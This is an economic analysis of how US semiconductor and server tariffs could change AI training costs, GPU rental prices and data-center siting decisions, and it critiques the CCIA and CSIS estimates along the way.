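A developer that rents its machines also pays for the cloud company's profit and other costs. Cottier and colleagues' estimates were about twice as high when based on rental prices as when based on owning the hardware. If the cloud company passed on exactly what the tariff added to its hardware costs, the developer's bill would rise by the same dollar amount as if it owned the hardware, but by only about half the percentage.

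### How much of the hardware is imported?

An imported share of 90% is a reasonable estimate for AI servers, but the evidence supports only a rough figure. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) cites a World Trade Organization estimate that imports make up 70–90% of spending on AI computing equipment. It also cites US Census Bureau figures showing that the country imports more than 95% of its servers.

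The imported share in the formula is the share of the buyer's bill that customs would tax. Foreign companies produce a smaller share of the hardware's value because American companies do most of the chip design (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026). Customs would tax that design work too if it were included in the price of an imported server.

The first-sale rule could reduce the taxed share. In the last row of the table, the dutiable value is 40% of the buyer's price, the hypothetical ratio from the earlier example of resold boards. The cost increase falls by more than half, even though the imported share of the hardware stays the same. A company whose contracts qualify for the rule could therefore pay much less in tariffs than a rival that uses the same chips.

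### When part of the cluster predates the tariff

A company doesn't owe a new tariff on machines that have already entered the country. If it bought some of its cluster earlier, the increase in the formula has to be multiplied by the share of hardware costs that comes from machines imported after the tariff:

| Share imported after the tariff | Increase at 92% pass-through | Increase at 53% |
|---|---|---|
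| 25% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| 75% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 12.4% | 7.2% |

Machines bought before a tariff would protect a developer only briefly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that AI computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. If a developer's capacity grew at that rate after a tariff and it kept all its old machines, the new ones would provide about 62% of its capacity after one year and 85% after two. At 92% pass-through, a run spread evenly across the fleet would cost about 7.6% more after one year and 10.6% more after two. These estimates treat a machine's share of capacity as its share of cost, which is only roughly true.

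Developers also tend to put their largest runs on their newest machines. Epoch AI's Ben Cottier found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024. A site opened a year after the tariff would probably hold few machines bought before it, so a run there would bear almost the full cost increase. Developers could still use the older machines for experiments at no added cost.

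Accelerators that a company already owned when the tariff took effect would cost no more in its accounts. But if the tariff pushed up rental prices, a company using them for training would give up the higher rent it could have earned. Economists would count that lost income as part of the cost of the run.

### CCIA's 15.6% estimate

CCIA uses almost the same formula to estimate how much a broad chip tariff would add to the cost of building data centers. It assumes that computing equipment takes 78% of spending, that 80% of the equipment is imported and that the tariff is 25%:

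0.78 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 15.6%

The 78% comes from the market-research firm IoT Analytics, which found that servers took 61% of data-center spending in 2024, networking 10% and storage 6.5%. The 80% is the midpoint of the World Trade Organization's range. CCIA assumes that buyers would bear close to 100% of the tariff because suppliers are so concentrated and there are few American alternatives, though the current shortage is a better reason for that assumption than concentration.

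The multiplication is correct and the inputs are plausible. The estimate would be 13.7% at one end of the World Trade Organization's range and 17.6% at the other. The share of the tariff passed on to buyers matters more. The estimate falls to 14.4% if that share is 92%, and to 8.3% if it is 53%.

CCIA's figure covers only construction and equipment. Training also requires electricity and staff, which a chip tariff wouldn't affect directly, so the cost of a training run would usually rise by a smaller percentage. This difference is partly offset because servers wear out much faster than buildings, which gives them a larger share of the yearly cost (60% in Epoch AI's model) than of the initial investment (about 56%).

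CCIA applies the 15.6% to $2.25 trillion, the part of McKinsey's forecast for US data-center spending that falls in 2026–2030. This gives an extra cost of $351 billion, or about $70 billion a year, if companies build everything they had planned. CCIA predicts that they would instead cancel, delay or relocate some projects. The $351 billion also depends on the spending forecast. If companies spent twice as much on data centers, the tariff bill would double, but the percentage would stay the same.

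The increase depends heavily on the tariff's rate and whether it covers servers. In CCIA's alternative scenarios, a 10% tariff would add about 6.2% to construction costs, a 25% tariff that exempts servers would add 4.7%, and a 10% tariff with the same exemption would add 1.9%.

The 4.7% estimate relies on the assumption that a server exemption would remove about 70% of the tariff burden. CCIA's spending shares allow a more direct estimate. Without servers, only networking and storage remain, at 16.5% of spending, and the formula gives 3.3%. The difference could represent chips and boards imported for assembly into servers in the United States. An exemption that covered finished servers but not those parts would again favor foreign assembly.

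### CSIS's four scenarios

CSIS estimates in a brief that about 54 cents of every dollar spent on US data centers goes to semiconductors. CCIA funded the brief and later used some of its findings, so the two organizations' estimates aren't independent, although both take much of their data from other sources.

The 54 cents comes mainly from McKinsey's estimate that servers account for 52% of data-center spending and storage for 12%. Chips make up 81% of the value of a traditional server and up to 87% in data centers built for AI, which are expected to receive nearly 80% of the spending. Chips in servers therefore account for about 45 cents of each dollar, and chips in storage add another 9 cents.

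CSIS doesn't count the chips in networking equipment, which accounts for only 1.5% of spending in McKinsey's figures. That share seems low for a training cluster. IoT Analytics puts networking at 10% of spending across all data centers, and Cottier and colleagues assumed 19% of hardware costs for AI clusters. So the true chip share could be a few cents higher.

CSIS then estimates how tariffs of 25%, 50% and 100% would affect a $2.7 trillion buildout. The table compares CSIS's results at 100% with those it would get by applying its stated import shares consistently to $1.44 trillion of chips.

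| Tariff design | CSIS's extra cost | Extra cost from its stated shares |
|---|---|---|
| A: All chips and products containing them | $1.44 trillion | $864 billion |
| B: Products containing chips, but not loose chips | About 20% less than A | $691 billion |
| C: As A, but with Taiwan exempt | $379 billion | $228 billion |
| D: Any of these, with companies investing in the US exempt | Minimal | Minimal |

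In Scenario A, CSIS assumes that the United States imports 60% of the chips it uses and that a tariff would raise the cost of only those chips. But it then applies the 100% tariff to all the chips, which adds $1.44 trillion to the buildout and raises the total by 53% to $4.14 trillion. Applying the tariff to only the imported 60% would add $864 billion, or 32%.

The lower figure follows from CSIS's assumptions, but it isn't necessarily a better forecast. The 60% import share is an average for all semiconductors, including the chips in cars and appliances, and the United States imports a much larger share of its AI chips. With a 90% import share, the extra cost would be about $1.3 trillion, fairly close to CSIS's published figure.

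CSIS may also have applied the tariff to too little of each machine's value. It counts only the chips, while the existing 25% tariff applies to the whole server. A broader tariff that worked the same way would cover all the computing equipment, which is about 65% of spending in McKinsey's figures. At a 90% import share, a 100% tariff would then cost nearly $1.6 trillion. Leaving out the import share raises CSIS's estimate and the narrow tax base lowers it, so Scenario A may be roughly right partly by luck.

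The problem with Scenario C is more serious, because its published cost of $379 billion is about two-thirds too high. CSIS estimates that 44.2% of the logic chips used in the United States come from Taiwan. Subtracting this from 60% leaves 15.8% of data-center chips subject to the tariff, but CSIS raises the cost of chips by 31.6%, exactly twice that share. It also applies the increase to $1.2 trillion of chips instead of $1.44 trillion, without explaining the change. A 100% tariff on 15.8% of $1.44 trillion would cost $228 billion.

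Even the $228 billion figure could be too high for AI hardware because, as CSIS acknowledges, Taiwan's share of data-center chips may be well above 44.2%. The result would also depend on how the exemption treated a server assembled in Mexico from Taiwanese accelerators and Korean memory.

At a 25% tariff, Scenario A would add 13.3% to the cost of the buildout by CSIS's calculation, or 8.0% after applying CSIS's 60% import share. CCIA's estimate of 15.6% is higher mainly because it applies the tariff to whole machines and uses a larger share for computing equipment. All three estimates assume full pass-through. The gap between Scenarios A and D is much larger, so Phase 2's effect on training costs would depend mostly on its exemptions. Nvidia, TSMC and the biggest cloud companies have all promised to invest in the United States, so a generous exemption for investors could cancel nearly all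 of the added cost.

In August 2025, CSIS estimated that a 100% chip tariff could raise the cost of AI servers by as much as 75%. The increase would be that large if chips made up three-quarters of a server's value, all of them were imported and buyers bore the whole tariff. The estimate is consistent with Ferragu's example of a $400,000 server, in which GPUs alone made up 70% of the price. CSIS's later figure of up to 87% would imply an even larger increase. If servers make up 60% of the cost of a run, a 75% rise in their price would make the run 45% more expensive.

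### The duties data centers already pay

Tariffs on metals and electrical equipment have a much smaller effect, because these goods are a small part of the cost of training. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that the tariffs announced that month would raise data-center construction costs by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage, but the total cost of running a GPU cloud by less than 2%. This is consistent with Epoch AI's model, in which the building, its power and cooling equipment and all the networking make up 29% of the yearly cost. A 7% increase in all of them would raise that cost by about 2%. The percentage increase for a training run would be smaller still once staff costs are included.

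Some parts face larger cost increases. Patel and colleagues expected optical modules, which connect servers by fiber, to cost 25–40% more. But inside a GB200 rack, the power, cooling and cable parts that might not qualify for an exemption made up less than 8% of the cost of materials, so a 25% duty on all of them would add no more than 2%.

Generators and turbines make up about 6% of the cost of a data center, transformers 5% and backup power supplies 4%, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an Investing.com article on research by the brokerage Bernstein. CSIS reported in August 2025 that American factories meet only about 20% of US demand for transformers, and estimated that tariffs on Mexico and Canada could add just under 10% to their price. That would add about 0.5% to the cost of a data center. Even a 50% tariff on every imported transformer, passed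 on in full, would add only 2%.

The administration also narrowed the metal tariffs in April 2026. CSIS reports that they now explicitly exclude GPU boards and server racks, and that large backup generators, switchgear and backup power supplies aren't on the list of covered products. Structural steel and some cooling equipment are the main items still exposed. American-made cooling systems don't fully avoid the tariffs, because 30–60% of their content is typically imported.

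Estimates of the total tariffs paid by AI data centers in 2025 are rough. In the company blog post *AI Data Centers Paid $6B+ In Tariffs In 2025*, Shedletsky (2026) assumed that a $3 million rack contained $600,000 of parts that were not exempt from tariffs. A 20% duty on those parts would be $120,000, or 4% of the rack's price. Multiplying $120,000 by 50,000–60,000 racks gave $6–7.2 billion.

This estimate is probably too high. Shedletsky assumed that every part outside the main circuit boards owed duty. Using Patel and colleagues' 8% instead would reduce the cost per rack to about $48,000. Many racks also entered the country as finished servers, which the April 2025 exemption covered as a whole, including their cables and cooling. The estimate fits better for racks that companies assembled in the United States from imported parts, though refunds of the emergency tariffs will reduce the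 final bill for some of those companies.

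## How do rental prices for compute respond?

A tariff on new servers would barely change the rental price of compute (what a user pays for an hour of one accelerator) in its first weeks, because the machines already in data centers would remain available. The price would rise over the next year or two if the tariff led cloud companies to install fewer machines. Data since 2023 can't isolate a tariff effect, because AI servers have been exempt from most US tariffs and other factors have moved rental prices much more than a tariff probably would.

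### Why rents would rise late

On any given day, the number of installed accelerators is fixed, so rent depends on how much users will pay rather than what the owner paid. An owner who charged more because its newest servers had cost more would lose customers to owners of older ones.

A tariff affects rent by slowing additions to the stock. Suppose that computing capacity would otherwise grow 2.6 times a year, the rate Epoch AI reported for November 2026, and that a 25% tariff reduces purchases of new machines by 10%. That is within the 7–12% range from the earlier two-region example. If rent rises by about 1% for each 1% reduction in the stock, the effect builds up like this:

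| Time since the tariff | Installed machines, compared with no tariff | Rent, compared with no tariff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −0.8% | +0.8% |
| 6 months | −3.8% | +3.9% |
| 1 year | −6.2% | +6.6% |
| 2 years | −8.5% | +9.3% |

Rents would rise about twice as much if users were half as sensitive to price, and less if developers could easily rent machines abroad. Rents might dip at first if companies rushed to import servers before the tariff began. Prices for multi-year contracts should rise sooner than hourly prices, because those contracts cover the period when machines would be scarcer.

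Owners of existing machines would gain without having paid any duty. If rents rose by 6.6%, a company renting out 10,000 accelerators at $5 an hour each, 90% of the time, would earn about $26 million more a year. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, written during the sharp rise in rents of early 2026, SemiAnalysis expected cloud companies with short contracts and many H100s to benefit most, because they could soon charge the new price. If a developer has already fixed its rent for five years, the gain goes to the developer instead of the owner.

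Rents might not rise at all if cloud companies still bought every machine Nvidia could supply, as seems likely while the shortage lasts. The tariff would then reduce the cloud companies' profits. So even if Nvidia passed the full tariff on to cloud companies, they could pass almost none of it on to developers that rent. Developers that buy their own servers would bear whatever Nvidia passed on.

### The break-even rent

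Over several years, rent does depend on the cost of new machines, because companies stop buying them if they don't expect to recover the money. The break-even rent is the hourly price at which a new machine just pays for itself:

break-even rent = (yearly capital cost + yearly power and operating costs) / hours rented per year

yearly capital cost = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

K is the purchase price, r is the cost of capital (the yearly return that lenders and investors require), and n is the machine's useful life in years.

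A B200 cost cloud companies about $40,000 in late 2025, according to Temple 8's *The Architecture of the Future*, an investor blog post. If accelerators make up 70% of a server's price, as in Ferragu's example, and networking takes 19% of hardware spending, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, total hardware costs come to about $70,000 per accelerator. The example below spreads that cost over five years at a 10% cost of capital and assumes customers rent the machine 90% of the time.

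By SemiAnalysis's figures, 100 megawatts powers about 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 accelerators, or 2.1 kilowatts each. A B200 should need similar power, which costs $0.19 per rented hour at Epoch AI's electricity price. The $0.50 for the building, staff and maintenance is an assumption.

| | No tariff | 25% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware per accelerator | $70,000 | $87,500 |
| Capital cost per rented hour | $2.34 | $2.93 |
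| Electricity | $0.19 | $0.19 |
| Building, staff and maintenance | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| **Break-even rent** | **$3.03** | **$3.62** |

The tariff raises the break-even rent by 19% if all the hardware is imported and the buyer bears the full duty. At Freund's 53% pass-through, the increase is 10%. The 19% is higher than the 12.4% estimated for a training run mainly because hardware makes up 77% of the break-even rent, compared with 60% of the training run's cost.

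Borrowing costs affect the break-even rent almost as much as the tariff does. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out GPUs, pays 7% interest on most of its debt, but that buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15–16%. Without a tariff, the break-even rent rises 17%, from $2.86 at a 7% cost of capital to $3.34 at 15%. The machine's useful life matters even more. If it lasts three years instead of five, the break-even rent at a 10% cost of capital is $4.26.

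Market rents can stay far from break-even for a long time. In early December 2026, a B200 rented for $8.92 an hour, according to an index cited in the Chinese financial news article *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (中财网, 2026). That is nearly three times the break-even rent in the example. 中财网 put the chip's payback period at about nine months. At $8.92 an hour, a cloud company could recover the extra $17,500 in duty in less than three months, so a tariff alone would be unlikely to stop it from buying. It would be more cautious if it expected rents to fall.

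H100 rents, by contrast, were below break-even in October 2025, when one-year contracts cost $1.70 an hour. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, lists a single card at $25,000–35,000, which implies a break-even rent of about $2.20–2.80 an hour with the other assumptions unchanged. Owners still rented out their H100s because $1.70 more than covered the running costs, and they had already paid for the cards.

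### What accelerators have rented for since 2023

*$2 H100s* (Cheah, 2024) reports that H100s were hard to find in 2023 and rented for about $8 an hour, but that by October 2024 seven resale markets offered them for less than $2. SemiAnalysis' index of one-year contracts reached its low of $1.70 in October 2025 and rose to $2.35 by March 2026. An index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 by mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

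The rental price of the newer B200 has risen faster. It more than doubled in six weeks in spring 2026 on an index published by Ornn, a GPU rental platform, as the venture capitalist Tunguz noted.

| Date | Accelerator | Rent per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 | About $8 | Cheah |
| October 2024 | H100 | Under $2 | Cheah |
| October 2025 | H100 | $1.70 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts |
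| March 2026 | H100 | $2.35 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts |
| October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 | EconoTimes, transactions |
| Early March 2026 | B200 | $2.31 | Ornn, in Tunguz |
| April 2026 | B200 | $4.95 | Ornn, in Tunguz |
| Early September 2026 | B200 | $6.38 | Ornn, in 中财网 |
| Early December 2026 | B200 | $8.92 | Ornn, in 中财网 |

These figures come from different measures, which can differ by more than any plausible tariff effect. In the same week that H100 transactions averaged $2.74, the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29% more. The B200's starting price is also uncertain. Ornn had it at $2.31 in early March, but Digital Citizen, a technology website, reported just under $5 in January and $5.50–5.80 by August. By Digital Citizen's figures, the B200's price rose modestly over the period in which Ornn's index more than doubled.

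Even two price indices for the same chip can differ. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide to the indices of the data company Silicon Data, describes a comparison from late May 2026. Silicon Data's H100 price had climbed slowly to $2.64, while Ornn's had jumped to about $3.20 and then dropped to $2.63. An economist using Ornn's data could have found a large price shock that is barely visible in Silicon Data's.

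Averages across several chips can also change because the mix of chips changes, even if no chip's price does. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that the median advertised price of the newest generation rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for chips released in 2020–2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. But the newest generation includes the B200, which cloud companies had hardly begun to offer in October 2024, so much of the increase probably reflects a more expensive mix of chips.

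### Do rents follow the tariff dates?

H100 rents were below $2 six months before the worldwide tariffs of April 2025 and $1.70 six months after. These two figures come from different measures and could miss a brief jump in April, but they show no sign of a lasting increase. There was little reason to expect one, because the administration exempted servers within days.

**January 2026** is the only date when the timing suggests a possible link. Silicon Data's H100 price rose by 10% between December and January, and the 25% chip tariff took effect on 15 January. But the tariff covered neither the H100 nor machines for large US data centers. The increase was also too fast. Under the assumptions above, a tariff on every new server would raise rents by less than 1% in its first month. The B200's price didn't change, which suggests that customers wanted H100s in particular.

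No new tariff on AI servers took effect in August 2026, but Hsiao reported late that month that the data-center exemption was under review. Ornn's B200 price then rose by 40% in three months. Between May and November, Silicon Data's B200 price rose by 28% for hourly rental, 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts, according to *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. If renters had been preparing for a tariff, prices for long contracts should have risen faster than hourly prices. Their slower rise doesn't rule out a tariff effect, because renters who expected a large new supply of chips would also have paid less for long contracts.

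Futures prices may soon provide a better test. CME Group, which runs several of the largest US futures exchanges, planned to start trading futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indices on 5 October 2026. If the price of a contract for late 2027 jumped within hours of a tariff announcement, economists could attribute the jump to the tariff much more confidently than they can attribute changes in monthly rents.

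### The memory shortage

The memory shortage of 2025–2026 is the event in the data most like a tariff, because it also made new servers more expensive without affecting those already installed. SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach roughly four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers raised their prices by considerably more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned purchases, as they might under a tariff.

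H100 rents rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, but the shortage probably caused only part of this. Most machines that a cloud company decided not to buy in January would have entered service months later, but hourly rentals of every type of GPU had already sold out by March. Demand was also growing, so the 38% can't be used to estimate a tariff's effect.

A tariff could raise the cost of the accelerator itself more than the memory shortage did. Nvidia's margin forecast, discussed earlier, implied that expensive memory had added about $3.50 to the cost of a product selling for $100, while a 25% tariff could add up to $25. Cloud companies also had to pay more for the ordinary memory in the rest of the server. The shortage may have lasted well beyond the spring, since *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (Bendle, 2026) reported in August that memory costs were still driving up the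 price of consumer graphics cards.

### AI agents and new chips

SemiAnalysis attributed much of the demand in early 2026 to AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks and use far more computing power than a chatbot answering a question. It argued that AI tools were worth five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. If so, even a slightly smaller stock of machines would raise rents noticeably. Tunguz found that jumps in the B200's price coincided with releases of major AI models, although the index covers too short a period to show that the releases caused the jumps.

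Paid use of large models, measured in tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), rose by 79% between October and November, while the average price fell by 39%, so spending rose by only 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the falling prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. When prices are falling, a developer would find it hard to pass a tariff-related increase in compute rent on to its customers.

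New chips usually push down the rental prices of older ones. Temple 8 estimates that a B200 produces about 12,300 tokens a second and an H100 about 3,000. The B200's rental price was $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, an H100 would have to rent for about $2.32 an hour to match the B200's cost per token. A 25% tariff is small next to a fourfold gain in output, so the cost of computation could keep falling after a tariff, though it would be higher than without one.

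SemiAnalysis found that H100 rents rose, although before late 2025 most people in the industry had expected the B200's arrival to lower them for this reason. It attributed the rise to demand growing faster than the new machines arrived, and to the H100 remaining good value for some training work.

### The November 2026 price drop

Rents for multi-year contracts on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30–40% within a few weeks in November 2026. This figure comes from The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, as summarized in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Cheah, who runs Featherless AI, reported a smaller drop, of 20% from the October average, for new three-to-five-year contracts on B200s and B300s. Both drops are at least as large as the 19% that a fully passed-on tariff adds to the break-even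 rent.

财联社 attributes the fall in US rental prices partly to a new US export rule. The rule limits the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad, which left more available to American customers. A trade barrier can therefore lower US rents as well as raise them. Higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers also reduced demand. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that AI startups were quietly trying to rent out capacity they had committed to.

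Expensive credit can lower rents by reducing what developers can afford, or raise them by discouraging cloud companies from adding machines. This makes its effect difficult to separate from that of a tariff. *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, cites tighter credit as a possible reason that H100 rents had risen by nearly 60% in a year.

The drop also varied by cluster size. SpaceX, which rents out part of its AI data centers, cut the price of small clusters of B200-generation chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11 (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said prices for the large clusters used to train big models were still rising. An hourly index could therefore fall while a frontier developer's costs rise.

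### How contracts delay the effect

Most rental spending goes through contracts with private prices. SemiAnalysis divides the market into short rentals of up to three months, contracts of three months to about three years, and agreements of four or five years. AI developers dominate the longest agreements, often renting 24,000 to 48,000 accelerators at once. Cloud companies rarely change their posted hourly prices and instead let the share of machines in use vary, so those prices could stay the same for months after a tariff.

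Once a developer's contract expired, the owner could charge the higher market rent, even on servers that entered the country duty-free. Locking in a price early could also be expensive. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were so worried about finding capacity later that they were paying more than the current hourly rate for long contracts. A company that signed such a contract for B200s that month, when Ornn's index stood at $4.95, would have been better off by December than one that had waited.

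## Would tariffs move data centers to other countries?

A broad 25% US tariff on servers would probably lead companies to build some future data centers abroad, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many. US tariffs don't seem to have had this effect so far, which is unsurprising because most AI servers enter the country duty-free. A 25% tariff would raise the cost of a server installed in Texas but not of the same server installed in Canada, Finland, the Gulf or Malaysia. Whether a company builds elsewhere depends on how the saving from avoiding the tariff compares with other differences between the sites.

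### How much would a builder save by going abroad?

The tariff would add roughly 7–16% to the cost of building and equipping a US data center. The upper figure is CCIA's 15.6%, which applies if buyers pay the whole tariff, and the lower one applies if suppliers absorb about half.

The upper figure is usually the better guide to choosing a site, even if suppliers cut their prices. When Nvidia charges the same pre-duty price everywhere, a price cut that offsets part of a US tariff also makes its chips cheaper abroad, so an imported server still costs 25% more in the United States. The gap narrows only if suppliers give American buyers a discount they don't offer elsewhere.

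The table below, an original calculation, shows how much worse a foreign site could be before the saving disappeared. It uses Epoch AI's figures for a one-gigawatt data center that costs $38 billion to build and equip, has a total annual cost of $8.5 billion, and pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour for power. Based on SemiAnalysis's power figures, the site could hold about 480,000 accelerators. The calculation assumes that customers rent them 90% of the time.

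| | Tariff adds 7% | Tariff adds 15.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra upfront cost in the US | $2.7 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Extra cost per year | $0.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Power price abroad that cancels the saving | 17 cents | 28 cents |
| Delay that cancels it, at a rent of $8.92 an hour | 1.3 months | 2.8 months |
| Delay that cancels it, at half that rent | 4 months | 9 months |

Higher power prices abroad would rarely cancel out the savings from avoiding the tariff. Electricity makes up only 7% of the yearly cost, so a foreign site could pay two or three times the US price for power and still match the cost of a US site. Hydropower in Canada and the Nordic countries and gas power in the Gulf usually cost much less than 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, though power in parts of western Europe can cost more.

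**Time** matters far more, because rents are well above the cost of running the machines. The $8.92 is the hourly price of renting a B200 in early December 2026. Contracts for whole data centers are cheaper, so the last row is probably more realistic. Even then, a company would lose its entire saving if the foreign site opened nine months late.

Securing land and power can take years, so a company with a nearly finished US site would lose much more by starting over in another country than by paying the tariff. A company that hasn't chosen a site yet, or that already has spare power at a foreign campus, could move for much less.

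American sites also face delays. Local opposition blocked $68 billion of US data-center projects in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026). TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports the first-quarter figure. Many of these projects may move to another American county. But if a US site is likely to open late anyway, a foreign site's delays are a smaller disadvantage.

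**Financing** can cost a builder almost as much as the tariff, as the earlier rental example showed. An independent developer that pays high interest in the US bond market might find cheaper financing abroad, for example from a Gulf government that wants a data center. A hyperscaler that pays from its own cash flow has less to gain from foreign financing.

**Taxes** currently favor the United States slightly. Since July 2025, US law has again let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it. For servers otherwise written off over five years, the immediate deduction is worth about 3–5% of the purchase price, at a 21% tax rate and a 10% cost of capital. Equipment used mainly outside the country doesn't qualify.

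Export licences can rule out a site altogether, since a cheap location is useless without accelerators. *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the US Commerce Department put new restrictions on overseas AI facilities in November 2026, and that at least two chipmakers suspended some shipments in response. A builder would probably face less of this risk in Canada or Finland than in Malaysia, where Chinese companies have been training models in rented data centers.

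### A tax on building abroad

President Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he wanted a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers overseas. He indicated that he hadn't discussed the idea with White House officials first, and the government has given no details. Deutscher points out that it isn't clear which facilities would count, because many foreign data centers run AI alongside ordinary cloud services.

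A tax on American companies' data centers abroad would have to be as much as $5.9 billion on a one-gigawatt site to cancel the advantage that a broad 25% tariff gives to building overseas. American companies would then pay more wherever they built, and some would build less. The tax might not apply to foreign-owned cloud companies, such as Britain's Nscale. An American developer could rent from one of them and avoid both the tariff and the tax, unless the tax covered rentals.

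US companies already build data centers abroad, even without a tariff. Amazon's cloud division plans to invest €18 billion in Germany in 2027, partly in data centers, and Google has committed €13 billion to computing infrastructure in Finland. So if foreign construction grew after a tariff, economists would have to separate the tariff's effect from growth that was already under way.

Spending on data center buildings in the United States is still rising quickly. Downing (October 2026) reported in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace* that this spending, which excludes servers, had grown by 73% in a year.

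### CCIA's estimate of lost projects

The most detailed forecast of how builders would react comes from CCIA, the industry association behind the 15.6% figure. In June 2026, CCIA estimated that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would lead companies to delay, cancel or relocate about 20% of the US data-center spending planned for 2026–2030. It divided the $2.25 trillion of planned spending among three kinds of builder:

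| Builder | Share of planned spending | Share affected | Amount affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | 60% | 10% | $135 billion |
| Independent developers | 30% | 40% | $270 billion |
| Others, including companies building for their own use | 10% | 20% | $45 billion |
| **All** | **100%** | **20%** | **$450 billion** |

The percentages in the third column are assumptions. CCIA explains why independent developers should react more strongly than hyperscalers, but it doesn't derive the percentages from past investment decisions or a survey. The total depends mostly on the 40% assumed for independent developers. If they held back only 20% of their spending, the overall share would fall to 14% and the amount to $315 billion.

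CCIA also doesn't separate delay, cancellation and relocation. It counts a data center that opens in 2032 instead of 2030 the same as one built in Norway or never built, so the $450 billion doesn't measure how much computing capacity would move abroad. CCIA discusses foreign sites mainly for the smallest group of builders, which it expects will find Canada, Ireland, the Nordic countries and the Gulf more attractive. Even if that group's entire $45 billion went abroad, it would be only 2% of planned US spending.

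In October, CCIA doubled the estimate to $900 billion, now covering 2027–2031. The increase came from a larger forecast of data-center spending, not from new evidence about how companies would react. If CCIA still assumed 20% of spending was at risk, its new spending forecast would be $4.5 trillion.

The earlier two-region example assumed that buyers purchase about 1% less when the price rises by 1%. On that assumption, which isn't based on data from AI companies either, a 15.6% cost increase would reduce construction by about 13%, or roughly $300 billion of the original $2.25 trillion. This rough figure is smaller than CCIA's estimate, which shows that CCIA expects builders to be fairly sensitive to cost.

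CCIA's other scenarios imply even greater sensitivity to small tariffs. It estimates that a 10% tariff that exempted servers would raise construction costs by 1.9% and affect about 3.6% of planned spending, or 1.9% of spending for each 1% increase in costs. Under the full 25% tariff, that falls to 1.3%. CCIA's figures rise steadily with the tariff, with no sudden jump, though it describes a "cliff" at which independent projects stop being profitable.

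These estimates also serve a purpose. As Stan notes, CCIA's members include the companies that would pay the tariff.

### Would the tariff wipe out developers' profits?

CCIA bases its 40% figure on an argument about debt. Independent developers borrow most of the money for a project and typically expect a return of 11–19% a year on the part they invest themselves. CCIA says that a 15.6% increase in costs would use up roughly all of that return. This claim compares a one-time cost with a yearly return, so it needs to be tested with an example.

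Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a project, $70 million of it borrowed at 8% interest. The project brings in $26.4 million a year for five years after running costs, and the developer repays the loan over the same period. The developer then earns about 14.5% a year on its own $30 million.

If a tariff raises the cost to $115.6 million and the developer borrows the same proportion, it must invest $34.7 million of its own money. After loan payments, it receives about $30.6 million over the five years, so it loses money. If the project lasted ten years and brought in $16.3 million a year, the tariff would cut the return from about 14% to under 4%. CCIA's argument therefore holds as long as the project's income stays the same.

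That condition may not hold. The developer could restore its original return by earning 15.6% more a year after running costs. B200 rents are far above break-even, so some developers could easily absorb a tariff. A tariff would hurt developers most if they had promised customers a fixed price but not yet imported the servers.

CCIA also groups together companies that the tariff would affect differently. CoreWeave buys GPUs and rents them out, while Vantage mainly builds data centers and leases the space to customers, who usually bring their own servers. A server tariff would hardly raise Vantage's construction costs, though it could reduce demand for its buildings.

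CCIA cites the March 2026 cancellation of 600 megawatts of capacity at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, as evidence that financial shocks can stop large projects. The developers were under financing strain, and no broad server tariff was in effect. The cancellation suggests that independent projects are fragile, but one case can't show whether a tariff would affect 40% of them.

### Why SemiAnalysis expected little effect

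In April 2025, Patel and colleagues concluded that the new tariffs would mostly not make the United States less competitive on the cost of AI infrastructure. Their conclusion seems to contradict CCIA's view because they studied a different tariff. It relied on GPU servers entering duty-free, particularly from Mexico, so only the building and its equipment became more expensive.

Those parts have little effect on the total cost, so Patel and colleagues were more worried that economic uncertainty and higher interest rates would make it harder to raise money.

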